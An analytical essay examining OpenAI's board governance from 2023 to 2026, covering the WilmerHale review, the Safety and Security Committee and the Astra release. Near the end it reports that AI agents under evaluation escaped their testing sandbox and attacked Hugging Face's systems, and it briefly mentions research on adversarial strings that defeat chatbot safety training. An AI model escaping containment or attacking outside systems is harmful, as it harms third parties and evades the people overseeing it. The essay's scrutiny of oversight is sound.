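The absence of women got the most public attention. Emily Bell, founding director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, was angry that OpenAI had lost both its female directors and gained Summers. She cited his past remarks about women's "intrinsic aptitude" for science and his association with Jeffrey Epstein after Epstein's conviction for sex offences. She also wrote, incorrectly, that the chairman who had overseen the mess was staying. Brockman had been the chairman. Tangermann quoted Bell in *There Are Now Zero Women on OpenAI's Board* and added that a lack of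 diversity was a bad sign for a company whose products could reproduce social biases.

OpenAI had called the board "initial", and the three outside directors it added in March were all women, which settled the complaint about the number of women. Lenkov had also wanted directors with perspectives from other parts of the world. The appointments did less to address this, because the new directors had built their careers mainly in the United States.

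The complaint about the board's expertise lasted longer. Lau expected Summers and Taylor to bring "a sense of order" but thought they needed colleagues who understood AI well and knew the debate over its direction. Lenkov also wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge. Seligman brought legal knowledge, but OpenAI did not add a cybersecurity specialist until after March 2024.

Taylor and D'Angelo had backgrounds in software, so they could at least follow a technical discussion. Directors can also ask the company's researchers for explanations or hire outside experts. Few airline directors could repair an engine, yet they oversee the people who do. But airlines have outside inspectors and decades of accident records, and in 2024 nobody had anything comparable for advanced AI. A board that relied on OpenAI's own staff would also face the problem McCauley described, that directors could not trust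 the information they received. Altman's return added plenty of knowledge about AI, but the other directors might need to check his claims.

### The chief executive's seat

Altman's return to the board drew criticism both before and after it happened. When he returned as chief executive in November 2023, without a vote on the board, Mak Yuen Teen, who directs a center for investor protection at the National University of Singapore, said that Altman seemed "awfully powerful" and that the board might become a "rubber stamp". In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley stood by the firing and wrote that Altman's reinstatement to the board, together with the departure of senior safety staff, would "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance", as quoted by BGR.

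The other directors unanimously backed Altman's leadership, according to Reuters' *Sam Altman to return to ChatGPT’s board with three new directors* (2024), and OpenAI introduced new governance rules and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that his return came on the same day as the results of the law firm's review, which pointed to a "loss of trust" behind his firing.

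Altman's board seat was normal by the standards of large American companies, where chief executives usually sit on the board and outside directors can ask them to leave the room when discussing their pay or performance. He had only one vote in seven, and an outsider now chaired the meetings. INSEAD Knowledge pointed out in 2023 that Altman's "informal power looms large" even without a seat, so keeping him off the board might not have restrained him much.

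Giving Altman a board seat followed normal corporate practice, but it gave him a kind of influence he would not have had at a normal company. OpenAI's directors chose one another, so he could vote on who would supervise him in future, and there were no shareholders who could correct the result. This mattered in practice because OpenAI was still recruiting directors.

### Good at serving whom?

Much of the professionalization reading has the same problem. Many of the skills in the table are valuable because they help directors serve shareholders, as ordinary boards do. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors had to put the mission first.

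Some of the old board's critics overlooked that it was not designed to put investors first. Goldman, in *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing*, an analysis for CNN, wrote that a board's obligation is "first and foremost, to its shareholders", and named Microsoft as the most important of them. That would be a sensible starting point at most companies, but OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing to nearly the opposite. GUBERNA similarly asked how OpenAI could represent financial interests better, although the founders had designed the board to keep those interests from controlling it. Glass Lewis was more careful, seeing "a case that the board was fulfilling its duties" by protecting a safety-first mission, but criticizing the directors for failing to understand how employees and investors would respond.

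This second criticism still applies when the board is judged by how well it protected the mission. A board that wants to protect a mission has to keep the organization functioning, or at least know what will happen if it doesn't. The old directors lost control of OpenAI partly because they misread its staff and Microsoft. Directors with more experience of partners and employees might have been better at putting safety first, if they had wanted to.

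Other professional advice fits OpenAI's mission less well. Fortune (2023) reported that Satya Nadella wanted changes to the company's governance because "surprises are bad". Investors reasonably dislike surprises, but directors who learn that a product is dangerous may have to stop it suddenly. Lenkov told MacLellan that the new directors should show "unequivocal support for Sam Altman" so that employees could get back to work. This would have calmed the company, but two of the three directors had yet to oversee the investigation into his dismissal, so the board would have announced its confidence in Altman before finding out whether he deserved it.

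Taylor's success at Twitter is ambiguous in the same way. He helped get Twitter's shareholders the price Musk had promised them, which was the board's job. In doing so, he showed that he could stand up to a difficult man and see a hard decision through. But because shareholders' interests came first at Twitter, we can't infer what he would do if the right decision for OpenAI's mission cost investors billions of dollars.

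### What experience adds and what it does not

Conventional expertise could help prevent problems like the one with the two GPT-4 enhancements that Altman had reported as approved when they were not. Large companies commonly have outside auditors report directly to a committee of the board, so the directors do not depend on the chief executive's summary. Seligman, who had overseen compliance at Sony, would know how such arrangements work. If OpenAI's directors had received the safety committee's decisions directly, they would have seen the discrepancy at once.

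Even with accurate information, directors would have to decide how dangerous the two unapproved enhancements were, and the new board was probably less equipped to do that. Sutskever could have judged the technical evidence himself, and Toner knew how other AI companies handled similar decisions. Desmond-Hellmann's experience in drug development might help her ask what tests OpenAI had run and what result would count as a failure, but she would need someone else to assess the answers.

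The board would then have to act, perhaps by delaying a release that customers were waiting for. The new directors' standing with Microsoft and the staff would help, but they could not decide from experience alone how much revenue to give up to avoid an uncertain danger, because that depends on what they think the company is for.

Conventional expertise probably makes a board better at finding out what is happening at a company and at carrying out its decisions. It does little to help directors recognize an unfamiliar danger, and it doesn't determine how much they will sacrifice to avoid one. The new directors could have been a stronger check on Altman if they cared about safety as much as the old ones did, but if they cared less, their competence would make OpenAI better run without making it more cautious.

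INSEAD Knowledge doubted that the old board could have done the job anyway, arguing that no six people know enough to decide how fast and how safely AI should develop for all of humanity, and that such questions belong with governments or the whole industry. If so, the board's loss of safety expertise mattered little. But the old directors also had the more modest duty of checking that one company followed its own safety procedures and told them the truth about it. Six people can do that, and they will do it better if some of them understand the procedures.

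INSEAD Knowledge also suggested that OpenAI should have given its business a separate board in 2019, with its own mission and some directors shared with the nonprofit. It cited the German engineering group Bosch, where a charitable foundation receives dividends while a separate trust holds the voting rights. Under a similar arrangement, experienced executives could have run OpenAI's business while the nonprofit kept directors who specialized in the mission. OpenAI kept a single board for both, so each seat given to an executive was unavailable to a safety specialist.

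Professionalization and a loss of safety oversight can happen together without anyone planning a purge. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, took Altman's reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted from its original commitments. It applied the term "amoral drift", which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal protections. Each step can look reasonable when a company in crisis appoints directors whom investors trust, then adds a lawyer and two more executives. But the company can end up with a board that runs smoothly and seldom asks whether the company should be building the product at all.

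A similar trade-off came up when OpenAI later proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The LessWrong post *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* argued that the plan would replace a legal duty to put the mission first with a duty to balance it against shareholders' interests. It called the result "a much more familiar and investor-friendly governance model". The post is a critic's account of a proposal and not of the final terms, but "familiar" was accurate, and a structure can be easier for investors to understand precisely because it requires less of directors.

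The professionalization reading explains why OpenAI wanted Seligman's legal experience or Desmond-Hellmann's record of running a large charity, but not why none of the seven directors specialized in AI safety. Lau wanted people who understood AI closely, and Taylor had promised experience in safety, so appointing a safety specialist would have met the standards of people who favored a more professional board. In March 2024 OpenAI could have added a safety researcher as an eighth director without giving up any of the executives.

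## What did the review of the firing settle?

In March 2024, OpenAI announced the end of the inquiry into Altman's dismissal and named Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo as directors. The old directors had demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving, and it was their best remaining chance to show they had been right to fire him. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, which both sides have quoted since.

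### Who ran it and what it covered

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review as a special committee of the board. On 8 December 2023, seventeen days after the settlement, they hired WilmerHale, a law firm that had investigated the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens of interviews" with members of the old board, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024.

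The review examined the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board on 17 November and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale also examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that the lawyers identified themselves. That description is broad enough to cover most of Sutskever's memo, but it does not mention how Sutskever, Toner and McCauley came to give up their seats a few days later.

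OpenAI's summary describes no specific incidents and names no witnesses, so readers can't tell whether the lawyers looked into the GPT-4 approvals or the Startup Fund, or whose account they believed.

### What WilmerHale found

| Subject | Finding, according to OpenAI | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing | Who was to blame for the breakdown |
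| The board's statement of 17 November | It accurately gave the directors' decision and reasons | Whether Altman really had been less than candid |
| Safety | The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development | Whether OpenAI had safety problems |
| Money and partners | Nor did it arise from concerns about finances, or about statements to investors, customers or business partners | Whether Altman had misled the board itself |
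| Foresight | The directors expected to ease internal management problems and did not expect to destabilize the company | Whether they should have expected it |
| Procedure | They acted on a shortened timetable, without notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond | Whether a fuller process would have ended differently |
| Authority | They acted within their "broad discretion" | Whether they used it well |
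| Altman's conduct | It "did not mandate removal" | Whether it justified removal |

After questioning the old directors, WilmerHale concluded that their public complaint that Altman had not been candid was their real reason for firing him. This finding has had little attention, although it helps the old directors most. It contradicts the theories that they were hiding a safety emergency or staging a coup for effective altruism, since both treat the complaint as a cover story. However, the finding is about what the directors believed, so it doesn't follow that Altman had lied.

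The review's finding that product safety concerns did not cause the firing is hard to reconcile with the story that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. But it is compatible with McCauley's explanation that she needed honest information because the stakes for safety were rising. The review also ruled out statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause, but it did not rule out statements to the board, which were what the directors complained about. Being misinformed about the GPT-4 approvals, for instance, could upset a director who had no worries about the model itself.

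The criticisms of procedure are easy to believe, since Sutskever, who voted for the firing, also called the process rushed. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi, the directors pressed Altman on a tense call after the firing to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied that he couldn't change his personality. Altman doesn't recall saying this. A conversation before the vote would have been far more useful, because by the time of the call the directors had already said publicly that they had no confidence in him.

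### "Did not mandate removal"

People have often taken this phrase to mean that the directors were wrong to fire Altman. On the day of the announcement, Gerut reported that the review had absolved the board but also found that it "should not have fired Altman". OpenAI's summary contains no finding that the firing was wrong.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to dismiss him. It did not say, at least in anything OpenAI published, whether dismissing him was reasonable or foolish. The finding leaves that question open because directors often have a choice. They have to dismiss a chief executive who has been stealing from the company, and they would be foolish to dismiss one for something harmless, but most real disputes fall in between, where sensible people will disagree about whether to keep him.

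Both legal findings were also close to inevitable, and would have been true of most chief executives this board might have fired, including some very bad ones. The 2016 bylaws let the board remove an officer with or without cause, so the directors would have been within their discretion even if their reasons had been poor. Boards rarely have to dismiss anyone for less than a crime or a serious fraud.

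WilmerHale's finding that Altman did not have to go implies that he had not lied to his board about something important, if the firm believed, as many people would, that a chief executive who tells such a lie has to go. But OpenAI has not published the standard the lawyers applied, and a firm asked about legal duties may well have used a more lenient one.

After hearing WilmerHale's findings, Taylor and Summers expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and recommended that the full board endorse the November decision to rehire them. This was the committee's own judgement. The law firm's published findings were consistent with it but did not require it. The full board was probably still just Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the committee would have had a majority on it. Taylor described the board's conclusion as unanimous, which means that D'Angelo, who had helped to fire Altman,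 agreed. He may have found the review persuasive, or he may have thought that a second dismissal would destroy the company.

### The exchange in The Economist

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined OpenAI "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could be a model for others. They had since concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that OpenAI had the best chance of any company of governing itself successfully, because its founders had designed its structure to protect its mission. If self-governance failed even there, they reasoned, governments had to start building rules for the whole industry.

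Former board members defended the firing. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) quotes them on the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". The Decoder reported that they accused Altman of working against that oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They rejected the former directors' account and pointed to the review, noting that Toner and McCauley had both contributed to it. They quoted its finding that the firing had not arisen from concerns about product safety. They added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They regretted that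 Toner was still revisiting matters the review had dealt with. The two sides had less to argue about on regulation. The Star reported that OpenAI's board agreed AI needs to be regulated.

Taylor and Summers's reply claims more than OpenAI's summary of the review supports. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. The published finding is only that such concerns were not the directors' reason for replacing him, which leaves open whether there were safety concerns serious enough to make replacing him necessary.

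Their own experience of Altman is relevant to whether he should have been chief executive in 2024, but it doesn't contradict Toner and McCauley, because the dispute was about what he had told earlier directors. Altman also had strong reason to be open with these two people, because they had just decided his future.

The former directors' argument also has a gap. They blamed profit pressure for the failure of OpenAI's experiment in self-governance, and that pressure was strong in November 2023. But a board that acts in a hurry, tells nobody and gives its chief executive no chance to respond may fail even without pressure from investors. One failure with two plausible causes is weak evidence that self-governance can't work anywhere. It better supports the more modest claim that nobody should rely on self-governance as the only safeguard.

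In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus defended the former directors' good faith. He pointed out that the old board let Altman return when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted OpenAI to collapse. He conceded that parts of Taylor and Summers's essay were true, such as its account of talks with governments, but he wasn't sure they had written it in good faith.

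### Findings that nobody wrote down

Taylor and Summers cited the review as an authority, but readers could not check it. Some readers assumed a longer document existed. *An OA update*, a forum post from shortly before the announcement, described the two directors as neutral arbitrators whom OpenAI had brought in "to oversee the report".

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Farrow said in an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that they had confirmed the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings. The only public account was what he called an "800-word press release". He contrasted this with the firm's work on Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages, and said many legal experts he spoke to found the decision not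 to produce a written report extraordinary. Tech Brew cited the missing report as one of several examples of eroded safeguards at OpenAI.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had deceived their shareholders about their accounts, and the public had a strong claim to know how. OpenAI was private, and its directors had not accused Altman of fraud. Companies also have ordinary reasons to take a law firm's advice orally. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain a written report, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk filed his current case against OpenAI later in 2024. A written report could also have exposed employees who had spoken to the lawyers about a chief executive they still worked for. And if only two people had to decide, they could do so after hearing the lawyers and asking questions.

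Protecting witnesses is a good reason to keep a report confidential, but a weak reason not to produce one. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation, but it isn't reassuring, because it implies that the findings might have been awkward for OpenAI if other people had read them.

Without a document, a director who was not at the briefings has to rely on someone who was. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings of the special committee but no briefings of the other directors. Farrow and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had heard the findings, and he said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had. A person with direct knowledge told them that this was "an absolute, outright lie," according to a passage thezvi quotes.

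That person is anonymous, and the denial shows at most that some later directors missed the briefings. Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed, but also said that board members were already complaining that the briefing "should have happened", which makes the anonymous account more credible. Some directors told the reporters that the continuing doubts could lead to "a need for another investigation".

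Memory has become a worse record of the review since then, because Taylor is now the only member of the special committee who is still a director. Summers left the board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, according to Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. Farrow thinks the matter could also become a legal problem if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because Delaware law lets shareholders demand a company's records. There was no report for them to obtain, but they might get the lawyers' notes if any survive.

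### How wide was the inquiry?

OpenAI described a broad review of management and governance. The New Yorker's account, as thezvi summarizes it, describes a much narrower one, in which Taylor and Summers limited the lawyers to specific claims of possible crimes and looked for a way to "acquit" Altman. Because thezvi is a harsh critic of Altman and is paraphrasing, his summary deserves some caution.

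The meaning of the main finding depends on which side is right. If WilmerHale weighed everything in Sutskever's memo, then experienced lawyers found the whole pattern tolerable enough for the board to keep Altman. If they were only looking for crimes, "did not mandate removal" means little more than that they found none.

A narrow inquiry would also have been a poor way to assess the directors' complaint. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of smaller incidents. Lawyers who assessed each incident separately could decide that none was serious enough for dismissal without ever considering them together. Judging a pattern requires comparing the incidents and the evidence for each, which is difficult to do without writing anything down.

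Some of the investors who fought for Altman's return might have wanted to see such a document. Farrow told The Verge that many of them acted on partial information and now think they would have worried more if they had known the directors' full case. One prominent investor said they had given Altman the benefit of the doubt, but it now seemed clear that nobody had disciplined him severely enough.

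The Musk trial covered some of the same history, and Taylor and Sutskever both testified. Fortune reported that Sutskever thought the conduct he described in his memo was damaging trust and productivity at the company, which agrees with WilmerHale about the cause of the firing. David Schizer, Musk's paid expert, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important jobs. According to Piedmont Exedra, he thought it appropriate for a board to fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. His view goes beyond "broad discretion", because it gives a charity's directors a good reason to act even when nobody has broken a rule. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony.

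### How much weight the findings can bear

Farrow called Taylor and Summers "the two board members Sam helped install". In a reply to Toner and McCauley, Taylor and Summers said the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both descriptions are accurate, because the settlement needed Altman's agreement and the old directors' votes.

Both sides had approved them, which made them acceptable as arbitrators but did not leave them free to reach any verdict. By March 2024 they had been supervising Altman for more than three months, at a company whose staff had threatened to quit unless he returned. Deciding that he should go would have restarted the crisis they had joined the board to end. A panel from outside the board would have been under less pressure, and people would have found it easier to believe.

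The findings are most credible where they were inconvenient for the people who published them. Taylor and Summers gained nothing by confirming that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers. They benefited a good deal from the finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and from the criticism of how the old directors handled the firing. Sutskever's testimony independently supports that criticism, but no comparable evidence supports the finding about Altman's conduct.

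Supporters of the professionalization reading can therefore cite the review as evidence that the old directors handled the dismissal badly, but not that the dismissal was a mistake. They also have to explain why a board with such experienced members let an important inquiry end without a written record.

The safety finding weakens any version of the purge claim in which the directors lost their seats because they had tried to stop a dangerous product. It doesn't show whether Altman or his allies wanted Toner, McCauley or Sutskever gone because of their views, since WilmerHale was examining why four directors removed Altman, not why three of them then left. The way the review ended gives some support to the milder claim that OpenAI lost an effective check on its chief executive. A board that wanted to keep a close watch on Altman would have made sure that every new director knew what the lawyers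 had found.

One reform OpenAI announced, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing, addresses part of the former directors' complaint because it could give the board information that has not passed through Altman. But a director who receives a hotline complaint about Altman has no written findings on earlier complaints to compare it with.

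## What has the board done about safety since 2024?

Part of the purge reading is that safety oversight at OpenAI ended or became much weaker once Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had left the board. There is now enough of a record to test this, but it is often unclear who made a particular decision. OpenAI's announcements usually say "we", which can mean the directors, Altman or the employees who test its models. When management chooses to pause a project, the company has acted cautiously in that case, but outsiders don't learn whether the board would have insisted on a pause.

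### The end of the superalignment team

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched how to control highly capable AI. When the team started in July 2023, OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

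Leike gave his reasons on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In his view, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Management normally decides how to divide computing power among researchers, and nobody has shown that the directors, whose expanded board was only two months old, took part in closing the team. But OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power, and a board that put safety first had good reason to ask what had happened to that promise before both of the team's leaders left. Any questions the directors did ask were not made public.

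OpenAI says the work continued. Zico Kolter, who now chairs the board's safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that about 200 people work on safety at the company. According to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, he said other teams are doing some of the research previously done by the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, both of which OpenAI closed.

So OpenAI did not give up safety research. But Leike complained about how safety researchers fared when they competed with products for attention and computing power. A team led by a co-founder, with a promised share of the computing power, could press for what it needed more easily than 200 people spread over several groups.

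### A committee with Altman, then one without him

The board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's post. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and recommend changes. As a member, Altman was helping to check decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

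The committee then recommended its own replacement. That September, Peters reported in The Verge that the committee would become an independent "Board oversight committee" with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Altman and Taylor left it, Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone.

This is one of the clearest safety decisions the board itself made, and it ended Altman's formal role in reviewing his own work. The board was hardly confronting him, since he had belonged to the committee that proposed the change. But it made D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, one of four people who could delay the company's products.

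Nakasone had joined the board in June and Kolter in August. Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, brought the cybersecurity knowledge that Lenkov had found missing from the initial board. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as The Decoder noted, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper showing that automatically generated strings of text could make chatbots ignore their safety training. He was the first AI researcher on the board since Sutskever.

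The board went about five months after its March expansion without a specialist in AI safety. That gap is short enough to fit OpenAI's description of the March appointments as a first step. Kolter's appointment counts against the strongest version of the purge claim, which implies that Altman's side would keep safety specialists away. But he takes a broader view of AI safety than people who worry mainly about human extinction. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about every safety and security issue that widely used AI systems raise, which would include chatbots that harm people's mental health.

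### What the committee can do, and what it has done

OpenAI makes most safety decisions below board level. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Management then decides whether to go ahead, and the board can overrule that decision.

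The committee's members are part-time directors, and senior managers brief them on the safety evaluations of major models. The old board depended on management in much the same way when Altman misreported the GPT-4 approvals. Kolter can ask better technical questions than most of the old directors could, but he still needs somebody to tell him when there is a problem.

When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, he would not say. At the trial six months later, he testified that it had "formally requested a delay" twice. He said the committee had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which had held models back too, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring whose authors work for two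 advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI.

This is the best evidence against the claim that effective oversight ended in 2023. Nobody has named a release that the old board delayed, so the committee has done more than the old board by that measure.

How much more is hard to judge. Kolter was describing his own committee's performance, and the published testimony does not identify the models or give the length of the delays. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait to repair a dangerous flaw. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for things management can easily accept.

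### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board dropped that part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Directors whose first concern was the mission would probably not have proposed giving up control of the company meant to carry it out.

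California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had investigated both plans over a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

When the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and gave the Foundation a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI has since sold more shares to investors, and Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may have shrunk to about 22 percent, while its value has risen to around $190 billion.

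Regardless of the size of its stake, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, because it owns a special class of shares, Class N. Certain major changes, including any change to the company's mission, also require the Foundation's written approval.

A stake this large pays for charitable work, but it also gives the Foundation's directors a reason to care about the share price. To address this, one of the conditions agreed with the attorneys general requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security matters. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so on a natural reading the company's directors could not justify a risky release by pointing to the grants it would fund.

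| Condition agreed with the attorneys general | What the public could see by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | The rule is in the company's charter, but no record of how directors apply it is public |
| The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety actions | OpenAI has not published the contract |
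| The committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company board's meetings | Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board |
| Within a year, at least one more director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
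| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report by September 2026 |

These conditions make the committee harder to abolish. In 2024, the board could have abolished it by a vote, just as it had created it. Now, doing so would also break OpenAI's agreement with two states. But this added protection is better evidence of what the attorneys general wanted than of what the board wanted.

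The restructuring also left nearly the same people on both boards. At first Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others were supposed to supervise decisions they had made themselves as company directors. The business now has its own board, as INSEAD Knowledge had recommended, but because of the overlap the Foundation's board offers little independent scrutiny.

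The simple-majority rule for dismissing the chief executive reportedly ended at the same time. If the new rules require a larger majority, the restructuring made it harder for the board to dismiss Altman, while giving it more power over releases.

### Who joined and who left

Summers resigned in November 2025 over his correspondence with Epstein. His departure supports neither reading, because it had nothing to do with AI safety and he had not been on the Safety and Security Committee. Simo had given up her seat earlier that year to become an OpenAI executive.

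Six people joined after March 2024. With Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman, they make up the Foundation's present board of eleven.

| Director | Joined | Background | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Cybersecurity and intelligence | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | AI research | Observer only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investment | Yes |
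| David Vélez | July 2026 | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Yes |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Head of the bank BNY | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI safety research | Observer only |

None of the nine people who vote on the company's board is an AI researcher, partly because the agreement with the attorneys general keeps the committee's chair off that board so that he has no duty to its investors. This makes Kolter and Christiano more independent, but they have no vote when the company's directors decide on budgets or strategy. Roose predicted in 2023 that cautious people might join but would lack a veto. He was right about the company's board, but wrong about the committee if its approval right works as the attorneys general described.

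Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano arrived had commercial ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers, and Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. D'Angelo is counted because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, buys a lot from OpenAI, and he is the only one of the six on the Safety and Security Committee. Such ties are common on corporate boards and don't show that a director is loyal to Altman, but several of the people who would have to approve an expensive delay have businesses that depend on OpenAI's products.

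### The committee and the attack of July 2026

Management made the most visible safety decisions in the first half of 2026. In February, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as the new head of preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Scandinaro warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, so Altman was evidently still willing to employ people with such worries.

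The board faced a much harder test in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests within days.

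Managers and engineers made these decisions. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. If the directors knew and let the tests go on, they misjudged the danger. If they didn't know, information was not reaching the board, much as McCauley had described, though this time nobody has accused Altman of lying to the directors.

The attack also exposed a limit of the committee's best-known power, its authority to delay a release. These agents did their damage during testing, before there was any release to delay. The agreement with the attorneys general covers the safety of "model development and deployment", so the committee had a duty to look at testing too. Whether it can stop an experiment depends partly on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

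Not For Private Gain goes further and rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The incident alone doesn't establish that, because engineers can misread a warning without thinking about profit. The decision to resume tests so quickly is more suggestive, because it fits a company in a hurry, but showing the reason for it would take internal messages or minutes.

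After the attack, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This oversight is the committee's clearest known part in the response. OpenAI published a technical report on the inquiry in August, but it never published one on the WilmerHale review. On 21 July, the day it disclosed its agents' part in the attack, OpenAI announced that two bankers, Vélez and Vince, were joining both boards. The board must have chosen them earlier, so their appointments were not a response to the attack.

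### Slowing Astra down, then releasing it

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that new security controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20 percent. OpenAI said these controls were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face attack.

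The delay and the extra computing were expensive, and a company that cared only about growth would have avoided them if it could. But it is unclear whether the committee demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Management was also following a written rule while regulators and reporters were watching closely.

The committee's responsibility for the framework itself is easier to establish, since its duties include overseeing OpenAI's safety processes. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also lacked safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model reached that level.

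OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company was still improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. OpenAI had promised in August to update the framework, but an attentive committee would have noticed the gap sooner.

OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say over the release of models such as Astra. If so, its members either approved the release of the first model OpenAI had rated critical or chose not to prevent it. That could have been a sound decision, because OpenAI had limited who could use the model's strongest cyber capabilities, but the committee has not explained it in public. TechCrunch noted that Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question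 about his view of them.

### A director who says OpenAI is not on track

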